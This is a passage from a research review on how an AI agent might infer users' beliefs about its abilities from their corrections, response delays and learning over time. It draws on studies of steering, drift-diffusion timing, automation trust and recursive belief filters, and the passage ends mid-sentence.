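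They call these normative assumptions, and an agent can't learn them from behaviour alone. One example is the assumption that the user is noisily rational, which rules out a person who always makes the worst choice and lets an agent infer wants and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) does this by updating the probability of every combination of a goal and a starting situation after each action. In that model, the person knows the true situation and the observer doesn't. A travel agent would have to replace the true situation with the one the user imagines, including what they think the agent can do.

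With an assumption like this, the agent can learn from situations where the explanations predict different choices. If the screen says "your card will be charged \$420", the user who wants the lowest price should go back to the \$280 flight, while the user in a hurry should stay with the direct one. A route without company rates would be just as informative, but ten more trips like the original one wouldn't be. The agent also has to assume that the user wants the same thing on each trip, though a single urgent meeting can change that.

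Noisy rationality treats bad choices as random slips, so if a user makes the same mistake every time, the agent will wrongly conclude that they like the result.

### Users who misjudge how the agent responds

People can repeat a mistake because they have a false belief about what their commands do. For example, a user may write "after noon" to mean departures after noon, while the agent interprets it as arrivals. When the user replaces the flight the agent chose with a later one, the agent may wrongly infer that they have changed their mind.

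*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring such beliefs. The method uses the exponential choice rule, but values each action by what the user thinks will happen after it ($T$), which may differ from what really happens. The researchers choose the task, so they know the reward and can search for the $T$ that makes the user's actions most probable.

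If the researchers watch only one task, this search can find an implausible answer. A player who is trying to reach one spot could press any button, and the choice would make sense if the player thought all the buttons led there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They also try a second restriction, which assumes that whatever the user expects a button to do is something one of the buttons really does. In simulations on a 7-by-7 grid with users who confused the direction buttons, the estimates improved with the number of tasks. The second restriction helped when users confused the buttons in the same way on every square, but it didn't help consistently when the confusion varied from square to square.

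Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The researchers used five attempts by each player at each of nine landing sites. Participants crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Among 100 random settings of the game's physics, the ones that best explained their play ran more slowly than the real game.

The researchers used this estimate to build an assistant that works out where the player expects a button press to take the spacecraft, then picks the action that actually takes it there. Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without, in varying order. They landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the assistant (both p < 0.0001). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

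The improvement suggests that the estimate was useful, but it doesn't show that the players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts too slowly might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real physics is too hard to think through. A slower spacecraft is presumably also easier for anyone to land. A direct test would ask players to predict where the spacecraft will go after each button press.

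The experiment also doesn't show that the method can tell users apart. The assistant learned from earlier participants' play, and when the researchers later fitted a model to each person's own play, they got the same result. The players seem to have made the same error, if it was an error of belief. An agent that estimates one user's beliefs needs to detect errors that other users don't make.

In a further simulation, a method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time did better than guessing, but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals. A travel agent could likewise start with trips for which the user stated exactly what they wanted, learn from those what the user expects phrases like "after noon" to do, and only then interpret corrections on other trips.

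### Corrections meant to steer the agent

A user who thinks the agent is learning may correct it to influence its later choices. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, give the example of someone who doesn't care for the first *Hobbit* film but clicks "like" to get more fantasy films. A system that treats the click as evidence that the user liked the film will be wrong about the user's taste and miss what the click shows about how the user thinks the system works.

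Colella and colleagues tested whether people do this. Their system tried to find the highest point of a curve by prompting participants for its height at one point after another. The 21 participants could see the whole curve and the system's current guess at it, and could enter any value the screen allowed. On a scale from 0 (the true height) to 100 (the largest possible deviation), their answers were off by 19.7 on average. With these answers, the system reached higher scores and improved faster than the same kind of system did with true heights.

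Some of the deviation had other causes. One participant, who did worse than the system with true heights, reported not understanding the task. Another gave random answers in some sessions to see how the system would react. In a small pilot that didn't display the system's guess, people were much worse at steering. An agent should therefore expect more strategic corrections when the user can see what it has learned.

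In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) sort the assumptions a system can make about its user into four levels:

1. the user behaves in a fixed way that the designer has specified;
2. the user has tastes the system can learn, and reacts to each item as it comes;
3. the user plans, but treats the system as something that doesn't change;
4. the user plans and expects the system to adapt to what they do.

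Only a system at the fourth level can recognise teaching. Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) built one in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*. It assumes that the user chooses answers by the exponential choice rule, valuing each answer by how good the system's later choices will be if they give it. If the user plans only one step ahead, their opinion of the current item does not affect the calculation, because the system has already shown the item and no answer can change that. A "no" then means only that the user expects to like the next item more after a "no" than after a "yes".

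Real users don't always plan, so Peltola and colleagues also combine this model with one of a user who answers plainly:

$$P(y) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{plain}}(y) + \alpha\,P_{\text{steering}}(y)$$

The system learns $\alpha$, the weight of the steering model, along with what the user wants. Suppose plain users reject a flight they like with probability 0.2, while steering users reject it with probability 0.7 because they hope to see more direct flights. Both reject a flight they dislike with probability 0.9. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the probability of rejecting a liked flight is 0.45, so a rejection doubles the odds that the user dislikes the flight. An agent that never considered steering would multiply the odds by 4.5.

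Assuming that everyone is steering is also risky. In simulations where the task was to find a target word among 100, a system that expected steering did much worse with a simulated user who answered plainly. The combined model did about as well with each type of user as a model made for that type.

Ten students and researchers then tried the word task. In each of 20 rounds, they had a target word and answered yes or no when the system asked whether another word was relevant to it. The system chose more relevant words with the combined model than when it took answers at face value, and the difference was significant after 12 questions. Çelikok and colleagues describe the same ten people, so both accounts come from one small study. The study measured how well the system chose words, but not whether participants were really thinking about how it would react.

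In these experiments, people knew that the system was adapting to their answers. Users of a real agent may only assume that it adapts, as many WordBot players assumed that WordBot remembered earlier games. If the travel agent forgets everything between trips, a correction meant to teach it is a sign of a false capability belief. Such corrections are easiest to recognise when they have no immediate benefit for the user. Someone who has already booked elsewhere but goes back to mark the agent's proposal as bad probably expects it to learn.

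### When the request itself was wrong

Sometimes the agent did exactly what the user asked, and the request was the problem. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a user may change a request while an agent is working on the web.

| Change | What was wrong with the first request | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | It was incomplete | "I also need to be there by noon" |
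| Revision | It contained a mistake | "Sorry, I meant Porto" |
| Retraction | It had unnecessary details | "It doesn't have to be a window seat" |

None of these messages has to reflect what the user thinks of the agent. A user would have to write "Sorry, I meant Porto" whether or not they trusted the agent. The agent should usually change the task without changing its estimate of the user's beliefs.

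An addition can be an exception. The user may have left out the arrival time because they thought the agent could see their calendar, just as some users in the web-agent study may have assumed the agent knew their usual brand of toothpaste. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because a language model wrote the messages.

Zou and colleagues tested whether agents can follow such changes. In 165 web tasks, they inserted the new message after 60% of the steps the agent had needed for the first request. When the message was an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, rose from 8% to 22%. Newer models may do better, but these failures would make corrections harder to interpret. If an agent ignores an addition, the user's next message may be a real complaint, which does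 reflect what they now think of the agent.

In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, a language model classified users by their behavior over a whole session. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and 8.0% of the others. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the details. A coding agent should therefore probably start with a low probability that a correction means the user changed their mind, although the figures count sessions rather than single corrections. Travel plans may change more often because they depend on other people's meetings.

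The agent's work can also change a user's mind. A user may not realise how much they would pay to avoid an 11-hour journey until the agent proposes one. If they then correct the agent, the correction is poor evidence that they thought it had the wrong aim, because they hadn't formed that preference before they saw the proposal.

### How reliably can anyone label the cause?

Large collections of real corrections could supply priors and likelihoods to replace the invented ones in the travel example, if someone could label why each user made the correction. The largest attempt so far is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who studied 20,574 sessions with coding agents. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to find and label breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or pushed back.

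Even finding the breakdowns was difficult. The model first extracted 29,896 candidates, and a second pass by the same model rejected 46% because the conversation didn't support them. Of 200 that survived, two experts judged 93% to be genuine. In some of the rejected cases, the model had flagged behaviour that it rated as bad, although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. In others, it had attributed a problem to the agent without having seen the relevant files. An agent that interprets its own user's messages could make both mistakes.

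Two researchers and the model then labelled 100 of these breakdowns. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion, and the last column compares the model's labels with the ones they agreed on.

| What they had to decide | Agreement between the researchers | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the breakdown | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| What form it took | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| How severe the damage was | 0.71 | 0.64 |
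| Whether it was resolved | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Average of all six labels | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The researchers agreed least often about causes. A breakdown could have several causes, and only identical sets counted as agreement, which lowers the score. They agreed more often about the form of the breakdown, even though the same rule applied. People who read the whole conversation can evidently identify what went wrong more easily than why it did.

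In 27% of breakdowns, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those cases, or about 12% of all breakdowns, the developer had left an important gap in the instructions. For instance, one agent took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling, when the developer wanted separate pages. These cases resemble the "missing information" explanation.

However, these labels describe why the agent went wrong, whereas a second-order model has to represent why the user thinks it went wrong. A developer who made a vague request may be convinced that the agent ignored a clear instruction. Users seldom write such beliefs down, so I would not expect a labeller to identify them more reliably than the actual cause.

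*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a language model to label developers' messages. A message counts as a correction if the developer says that the agent got something wrong, and as no pushback if they "add information the agent could not have had". Under these rules, "my meeting ends at noon" is no pushback if an AI travel agent can't see the user's calendar. But a user who thinks the agent can see it may well mean the remark as a complaint. Applying the rules requires knowing what the agent had access to, but to understand the remark, the agent needs to know what the user thought it had access to.

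Corrections without a message are even harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues leave out cases in which a developer silently rejects the agent's work or edits the code directly, because the conversation doesn't show them. These cases may be common. Baumann and colleagues found that developers committed only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote and chose not to keep most of the rest. The changed flight is a correction of this kind if the user just clicks on another one. The agent could then ask, "Should I look for direct flights on other trips too?" The answer would show what the user wants, but to find out what the user believed, the agent would have to ask something like "Did you expect me to know about your meeting?"

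## What can a delay tell the agent?

An agent can tell from timestamps whether a user swapped one flight for another at once or after half a minute. A user may hesitate before answering a question or approving an action, take a while to stop the agent after a problem appears on the screen, or pause after the agent has acted, when it hasn't asked them for anything. Most research on response times is about hesitation over a choice, where it is clear when the delay starts and ends.

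### Why close decisions take longer

Psychologists often explain hesitation with the drift-diffusion model, which predicts both what people choose and how long they take. A person choosing between two options gathers evidence bit by bit. Each bit is noisy, but on average the evidence favours the option they value more, and they decide once the total is far enough to one side. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, use this version:

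$$dx = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW, \qquad \mu = \beta(u_a - u_b)$$

Here $x$ is the evidence so far, starting at zero, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. The drift $\mu$ is the average speed at which the evidence moves. It depends on the difference in value between the options and on the person's sensitivity to that difference, $\beta$. The person chooses $a$ when $x$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and $b$ when it reaches $-\theta$. A cautious person has a high threshold, so they make fewer mistakes but take longer. Frydman and Krajbich (2022), in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information*, give the average time:

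$$E[t] = \frac{\theta}{\mu}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu\theta}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With a strong preference, the tanh term is close to 1 and the time is roughly $\theta/\mu$, or distance divided by speed. As the preference approaches zero, the time rises to its maximum of $\theta^2/\sigma^2$.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that without response times, the model reduces to the logit model of choice. For two options, this is the same exponential rule that describes the noisily rational user. An agent that already uses this rule can therefore add response times without changing its account of how users choose.

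Inferring beliefs from preferences takes another step. Suppose the travel agent asks "Shall I book it?" without showing how it will pay. Approving is worth 1 to the user if the agent can open the company account and −3 if it can't, because the agent then charges the full fare to the user's own card. Not approving is worth 0. If the user thinks the agent has access with probability $p$, approving has an expected value of $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$, which is zero at $p = 0.75$. The table uses $\beta = \sigma = 1$, with a threshold of 2 for an ordinary user and 3 for a careful one.

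| User's confidence that the agent has access | Chance that an ordinary user approves | Average time, ordinary user | Average time, careful user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.9 s | 3.0 s |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 2.8 s | 4.7 s |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 4.0 s | 9.0 s |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |

The slowest user in this example is fairly confident that the agent has access. The user who thinks there is a 50% chance of it refuses the booking quickly, because the risk clearly isn't worth it. A slow answer therefore suggests that the user's confidence is near the point where approving and refusing look equally good, and a quick approval suggests that it is well above that point. The agent has to know what is at stake to work out where that point is.

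The delay before a single answer is still weak evidence. For an ordinary user at 0.75, the standard deviation of the response time is about 3.3 seconds, almost as large as the average. The careful user who is 95% sure also takes nearly as long as the ordinary user who can't decide.

### How people read each other's hesitation

People seem to make this kind of inference without training. Gates and colleagues showed 415 participants videos of someone choosing between items in two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Participants rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on a scale that effectively ran from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). Each extra second lowered the rating by 2.9 points, from about 36 at 3 seconds to 19 at 9 seconds. About one in ten participants ignored the time and always gave the maximum rating.

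In a second experiment, the person chose A over B quickly and A over C slowly, and participants predicted that the person would choose C over B. Participants couldn't have inferred this from the choices alone. They were less sure than when the earlier choices settled the question, as the model also predicts.

The version most like a chat window used text messages. Someone replied "Hm" and then gave their choice either 2.0 or 8.9 seconds later, and the longer pause lowered the rated preference by 10.5 points out of 50. Whether a friend described the person as careful or as distracted after a rough day changed the ratings by only 2.5 points, but just a quarter of participants reliably described the distracted person as careless when asked. In a written version, where most participants did take in the description, it changed the ratings by 9.0 points and the timing changed them by 4.8. The model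 also predicts that timing matters more when the person is careful, but Gates and colleagues found this in only one of three experiments.

All of these results concern what observers infer from timings the researchers set themselves, so there was no real preference to check the inferences against. Frydman and Krajbich could check the inference against the truth. In their experiment, 72 students played in groups of eight, taking turns to guess which of two states was the real one. Each student saw the earlier guesses and a private clue that was right two thirds of the time. Students who went along with the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their own clue agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it didn't, so their response times revealed something about their private clues that their guesses did not.

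In half of the rounds, the screen also showed how long each earlier player had taken, and other students used this information. When students' own clue conflicted with the previous player's guess, they followed the clue 65.5% of the time if that player had been slow and 33.1% if that player had been fast. In the rounds without times, the figures were 42.7% and 38.0%. This is closer to an agent's problem than the bowls are, because students had to infer what someone else had reason to believe. But everyone had the same short task, and the observers knew exactly what kind of conflict could slow a player down.

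Users who know that an agent times them may also learn to disguise their timing. In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) found that buyers rejected an offer more slowly when they were giving up a better deal, so a buyer who wants to hide their interest has a reason to say no quickly.

### Slow for some other reason

Even if doubt makes people slow, a slow person may not be in doubt. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) object to this form of argument in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, where they criticize the claim that a choice must be intuitive if people make it quickly. A choice can also be quick because one option is much better than the other.

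In one experiment, 175 students decided how much of their money to put into a shared pot. When every group member received 0.3 units for each unit contributed, the faster half of the students gave less than the slower half (14% against 38%). When every member received 0.9 units, the faster half gave more (70% against 58%). A researcher who ran only one version could have concluded that generosity is slow and calculated, or that it is quick and instinctive, depending on the version.

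The travel agent could make the same mistake. If a user approves flights in two seconds and hotels in ten, they may doubt that the agent is good at choosing hotels, or the hotels may be harder to choose between. The agent should compare response times only across decisions that are about equally difficult, or estimate the difficulty and allow for it.

Caution and distraction can slow people down as well. *Thinking Takes Time* (Richardson and Keil, 2022) cites studies in which people took a slow response as reluctance after a request, as a memory failure after a trivia question, and as indecision between equally desirable options. Krajbich told Medical Xpress (2021) that researchers still have to work out when a fast decision shows confidence and when it shows thoughtlessness.

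### The same eight seconds from two users

People also differ in their normal speed. Suppose that one user of the travel agent typically approves a booking after 3 seconds and another after 10, and that being unsure about the agent's access doubles either time. Individual times follow a log-normal distribution, with about two thirds falling between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical time. Both users now take 8 seconds, and before seeing this delay the agent gave each a 50% chance of being unsure.

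| User | Typical time if sure | Typical time if unsure | Likelihood ratio for "unsure" | New probability of "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitually fast | 3 s | 6 s | 5.8 | 0.85 |
| Habitually slow | 10 s | 20 s | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Equally likely to be either | – | – | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The same pause is decent evidence of uncertainty in a user who is usually fast, and equally decent evidence against it in one who is usually slow. The agent therefore learns nothing from the pause without a personal baseline, meaning a record of how long this user usually takes on similar steps. It won't have one in the first few minutes.

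A baseline can also hide the belief the agent is looking for. If the fast user has doubted the agent's access from the start, their approvals will typically take 6 seconds, and the agent will take that for their normal speed. A better baseline would come from steps where access makes no difference, such as confirming a travel date. People also get quicker as they learn an interface, so old times should count for less. Finally, a baseline shows only relative speed, and *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* warns that the faster of two responses may still be slow enough to involve deliberate thought.

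### Drivers who saw the hazard and waited

The value and best timing of an intervention depend on what the user expects the agent to do. A user who thinks the agent will deal with a problem has a reason to wait. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied this with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The car seemed to drive itself, though a safety driver in the back seat could control it. The researchers told participants to supervise the car and step in when necessary. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds ahead, and the participants' car neither braked nor warned them.

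*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed two experiments in which 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an object even though they had their eyes on the road. Almost all of those who crashed (95%) said they had expected the car to act. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't make them steer earlier. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers supervising a car have to understand that they need to act, as well as look at the hazard.

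Pipkorn and colleagues then timed each driver's reactions from video. The table compares drivers who said they had trusted the car to handle the situation with those who said they hadn't. It leaves out four drivers who fell in between. Times are medians, in seconds before reaching the object.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible reaction | 7.6 | 7.3 |
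| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Start of steering | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Crashes | 21 | 0 |

Both groups noticed that something was wrong at about the same time, but the drivers with high trust acted later. The gap between noticing a problem and acting on it is therefore a better sign than lateness alone that a user overestimates the agent's ability.

Timely action is much weaker evidence of low trust than a delay is of high trust. Of the 55 drivers who avoided the object, 25 had high trust and 26 had low trust, so an observer who saw only that a driver avoided it could hardly have guessed what the driver expected of the car.

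Inattention may explain some of the crashes. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They tended to react later than the high-trust drivers who didn't crash, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit something may have found it easier to say they had expected the car to stop. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and delay only as an association.

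An AI travel agent can rarely tell when a user notices a problem. Suppose it displays "no access to the company account" and the user stops it only at the payment page. If the user read the notice, they may have expected the agent to find a way around the problem, or they may have waited because cancelling at the payment page costs nothing. If they never scrolled far enough to see the notice, the delay shows little about what they think the agent can do.

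### Timing a conversation in text

Evidence on what pauses show about people's beliefs about an AI agent seems scarce. The driving study comes closest, but it covers only a car and a single trust rating. Recent work on response times is still mostly about what people want. Echenique and colleagues found that adding response times improved predictions of how people choose between money now and money later. They also note that researchers can recover response times from ordinary timestamps, even in experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Agents' logs already contain timestamps, so a researcher could interrupt users after long and short pauses, ask what they think the agent can do, and see whether the answers differ.

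In a chat, such a study would first have to separate thinking from everything else that takes time:

- **Reading.** At 250 words a minute, a 100-word message takes 24 seconds to read, far longer than the differences in the tables above. The agent should compare replies to messages of similar length and difficulty.
- **Typing.** A click and a two-line answer aren't comparable. The time until the first keystroke is a better measure of hesitation, if the interface records it.
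- **Network lag.** The clock should start when the message appears on the user's screen, which can be seconds after the agent sends it.
- **Absence.** The user may be in another window or another room, especially if the agent has just spent several minutes working.

The estimate can be most wrong when the user is away. If the habitually fast user took 60 seconds to approve a booking, the calculation above would favour "unsure" by about 1,500 to 1, although they had most likely gone to do something else. If the agent instead allows a 5% chance that the user is away, and treats all delays up to ten minutes as equally likely in that case, the ratio for 60 seconds falls to about 1, while the ratio for 8 seconds stays at 5.8. A moderate pause can therefore be better evidence of doubt than a very long one.

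Pauses after the agent has acted are the hardest to interpret. The user isn't choosing between two options, so the drift-diffusion model doesn't directly apply, and they don't have to respond at all. They may be startled, checking the result, or satisfied and finished. The agent can still compare the user's pauses after similar steps. If this user usually writes again within 20 seconds of a search result but takes a minute after the agent asks for a card number, the request may have conflicted with what they believed about the company account, or they may have been looking for their card.

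## How can the agent keep track of beliefs that change during the interaction?

Users learn about an agent by watching it, so an estimate that was right five minutes ago may be wrong now. An agent can allow for this with a recursive filter, which revises an estimate in two steps each time something happens. The agent first predicts how the user's beliefs have shifted because of what it did or said. It then corrects the prediction using the user's response:

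$$\text{Predict:}\quad \bar{P}_t(m) = \sum_{m'} P(m \mid m', e_t)\,P_{t-1}(m')$$

$$\text{Correct:}\quad P_t(m) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, m)\,\bar{P}_t(m)$$

Here $e_t$ is what the user has just seen, and $P(m \mid m', e_t)$ is the probability that someone who believed $m'$ before seeing it believes $m$ afterwards. The correction step uses the same Bayesian update as for a single action, with the prediction as its prior. The filter is called recursive because the result becomes the starting point for the next event.

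Suppose the travel agent gives a probability of 0.8 to "the user thinks I can open the account", and then tells the user that it can't. If three in four users take this in, the prediction is $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$. The user then asks for the company rate again. Someone who still thinks the agent has access does this with probability 0.5, and someone who doesn't think so does it with probability 0.05:

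$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.71$$

The agent has learned that its message probably didn't get through. The table compares this agent with agents that leave out one step. All the numbers are made up.

| Steps the agent uses | "Thinks I can" after the message | After the user asks again | After the user doesn't ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict and correct | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
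| Predict only (open-loop) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correct only | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The agent needs to both predict and correct, because if it only predicts, it never notices that the user missed the message, and if it only corrects, it will probably explain the limit again to a user who has already understood it.

A user can read the message and still not believe it. Someone who is sure that the IT department enabled access last week will also ask again, and repeating the message won't help. Even with users who overlooked it, the agent shouldn't assume that the same wording will reach three in four of them the next time, because it has already failed to reach them once.

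### An estimate that clings to the old belief

*Detecting Changes in Mental Models during Interaction* (Wu, Zhang and Jokinen, 2024) describes Harry, a warehouse worker who can read a scanner's ultrasound signal but not its radio signal. One day he scans a box for radio frequencies. If he still can't read them, he has made a mistake and the scanner should offer help. If he has learned to read them, help will only get in his way.

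They tested whether a program could detect such a change. Ten participants played 12 rounds of a game in which they scanned boxes of electronic waste with up to four sensors, losing points for each scan, and then accepted or rejected each box. A table listed how likely each kind of waste was for a given set of readings. For the first five rounds, the table left out the radio sensor for half of the participants and the magnetic resonance sensor for the rest. All participants then received a complete table. The program compared the sensors that people used with the behaviour of simulated players who each had one of the three tables.

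On average, the program became more accurate at identifying the right table over the first five rounds. Its accuracy dropped in round 6, when it still favoured the old table, and recovered in later rounds. Wu and colleagues used each round's result as the prior for the next, without a prediction step to allow for a change between rounds. Their participants' beliefs were about sensor readings, but an estimate of beliefs about an AI agent would lag in the same way.

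The lag can be long. Suppose ten events each favour the old belief by 3 to 1. An agent that starts from even odds and assumes that beliefs never change ends up at 59,049 to 1. It then needs eleven equally strong events in the other direction before it favours the new belief. If it instead assumes a 5% chance that the user learns the truth before each event, the odds level off at about 37 to 1, and three contrary events are enough. However, evidence of this strength then can't make the agent any more certain than that, even when the user's belief is stable.

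### What users conclude from one success or failure

A constant 5% is a crude prediction. When a user watches the agent succeed or fail at one task, the agent needs to predict which of the user's other beliefs will change.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people revise their beliefs about a language model after seeing one of its answers. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left their estimate unchanged. To find pairs that did change people's minds, the researchers ran the survey in stages and trained a program after each stage to pick the next pairs. They collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks.

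The next step was to predict whether people would change their estimate, given the two questions and whether the model had answered correctly. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that the method ranks a pair of questions that changed people's estimate above a pair that didn't. Guessing would score 0.50.

| What the prediction uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only whether the model answered correctly | 0.60 |
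| That, and whether both questions come from the same task | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 0.64 |
| BERT (a small, older language model), trained on the survey | 0.81 |

BERT's score probably overstates its ability. The researchers used a selection program, itself based on BERT, to rank pairs by how likely they were to change beliefs, then drew the test pairs from the top 1% and the bottom 1%. Pairs in between would be harder to classify.

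According to BERT, people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (a probability of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32). Difficulty seems to matter too. A right answer to a basic question about colour hardly changes people's view of whether the model can answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to change it.

These revisions can make people's beliefs less accurate. Some participants who saw Llama-2 70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. An agent therefore has to predict both the true and the false conclusions that users draw from its successes.

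Vafa and colleagues predicted what people in general do after seeing one answer. They point out that individuals may generalise differently, that people's habits may change as they get to know language models, and that nobody has tested whether the effects of several answers combine as Bayes' rule implies. A filter for one user needs information on all three points, and on how far each belief moves.

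*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This seems to conflict with the finding that most single answers change nothing, though one answer to an unrelated question may be too little evidence to change a user's beliefs. If users do link abilities, a travel agent that admits it can't open the company account should also raise its estimate of the probability that the user doubts its access to public fares.

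Users also judge an AI's mistakes by how hard the task would be for a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people applied human notions of difficulty to a language model. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to highlight everyone near a railway track. Its rating fell by about 30 points if it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more if the person was easy to see.

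People sometimes react to mistakes more strongly than the evidence justifies. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people turned against an algorithmic forecaster after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it do better than a human. These experiments mostly measured overall judgments, so they can help an agent predict that a user's opinion of it will fall, but they are little help in predicting which specific beliefs will change.

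### Learning the prediction step from behaviour

Surveys like these need a lot of participants. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimated the prediction step from behaviour instead. They write the user's belief at one moment as a number or set of numbers, $\theta$, which changes with experience:

$$\theta^{t+1} = f(\theta^0, x^{0:t+1}, u^{0:t})$$

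Here $x$ is the sequence of situations the person has been in, and $u$ is what they did. Nobody knows the true $f$, and people may not learn as Bayes' rule prescribes. Tian and colleagues therefore train a neural network to find the $f$ and the starting belief $\theta^0$ that make people's actions most probable, assuming that people always choose by the exponential rule. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate the physics as linear and the person's reward as quadratic.

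They first tried this on simulated people, whose beliefs they knew. Some adjusted their beliefs a little after every observation, while others ignored small discrepancies, as a real user might overlook a small notice on the screen. As the network modeled their actions more accurately, its estimates of their beliefs also improved.

Twelve real people then learned to steer a robot arm with hand gestures while it drifted to one side. The robot used a model fitted to their behaviour to teach ten other people by modifying their commands, at first to exaggerate the drift. The ten people's commands came closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them than when they practised alone (p = 0.001). Tian and colleagues couldn't observe what anyone believed about the arm, so they used the quality of the commands as a substitute. The improvement shows that the model was useful for teaching,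 but people can get better at steering without being able to say how the arm behaves.

This approach predicts a single belief rather than a set of probabilities, so it doesn't show how unsure the agent should be about whether a particular person has learned something. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) keeps that uncertainty by using a particle filter, which represents a distribution with many guesses, called particles, each with a weight.

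In one example, a delivery robot tries to show someone how much it dislikes driving through mud. Each particle is one possible belief about the penalties the robot assigns to mud and to steps. When the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, an attentive observer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least twice that for a step. The filter then reduces the weight of particles that conflict with this inference, with larger reductions for those further from satisfying it. The observer might now think that the robot would take a four-step detour. In fact, the penalty for mud is only three times that for a step, so a useful next demonstration would show the robot driving through mud rather than taking four extra steps.

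The robot then tests the observer by asking which route it would take in a different place. If the observer answers wrongly, the robot gives more weight to beliefs that fit the answer and chooses another demonstration to correct them. In a user study, this reduced the regret in people's test answers (how much worse their routes were than the best one) by 43% compared with a baseline.

The filter also checks for evidence that contradicts all of its guesses. Before rescaling the weights to add up to one, it checks their total. If the total is very small, none of the particles explains what the person did, and the filter starts again with a new set. Any agent that uses Bayes' rule could do the same, because the denominator is the probability of the user's action under the whole list of candidates. The rescaled probabilities can't be used for this check, because they add up to one even when every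 candidate explains the action badly.

Testing people during the lessons seems to matter. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier system that chose demonstrations by predicting people's beliefs but didn't test people along the way. Choosing demonstrations this way improved people's results on difficult questions but worsened them on easy ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the lessons moved on from the early concepts too quickly. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses a particle filter of this kind with a fixed series of lessons, though the filter could also tailor the lessons to each learner.

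A travel agent can use some ordinary questions to check what its user believes, since an explicit test would be out of place. If it explains that it can't access the company account and then asks "How would you like to pay?", a user who missed the explanation may well reply "Through the company account".

### Models inside models

The user's beliefs about the agent may include beliefs about what the agent believes. A standard way to represent this is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. An ordinary POMDP describes a decision-maker who can't see the true state of the world and has to act on a probability distribution over states. In an I-POMDP, the hidden state also includes a model of another party, and that model has beliefs of its own. At level $L$, each interactive state is a pair:

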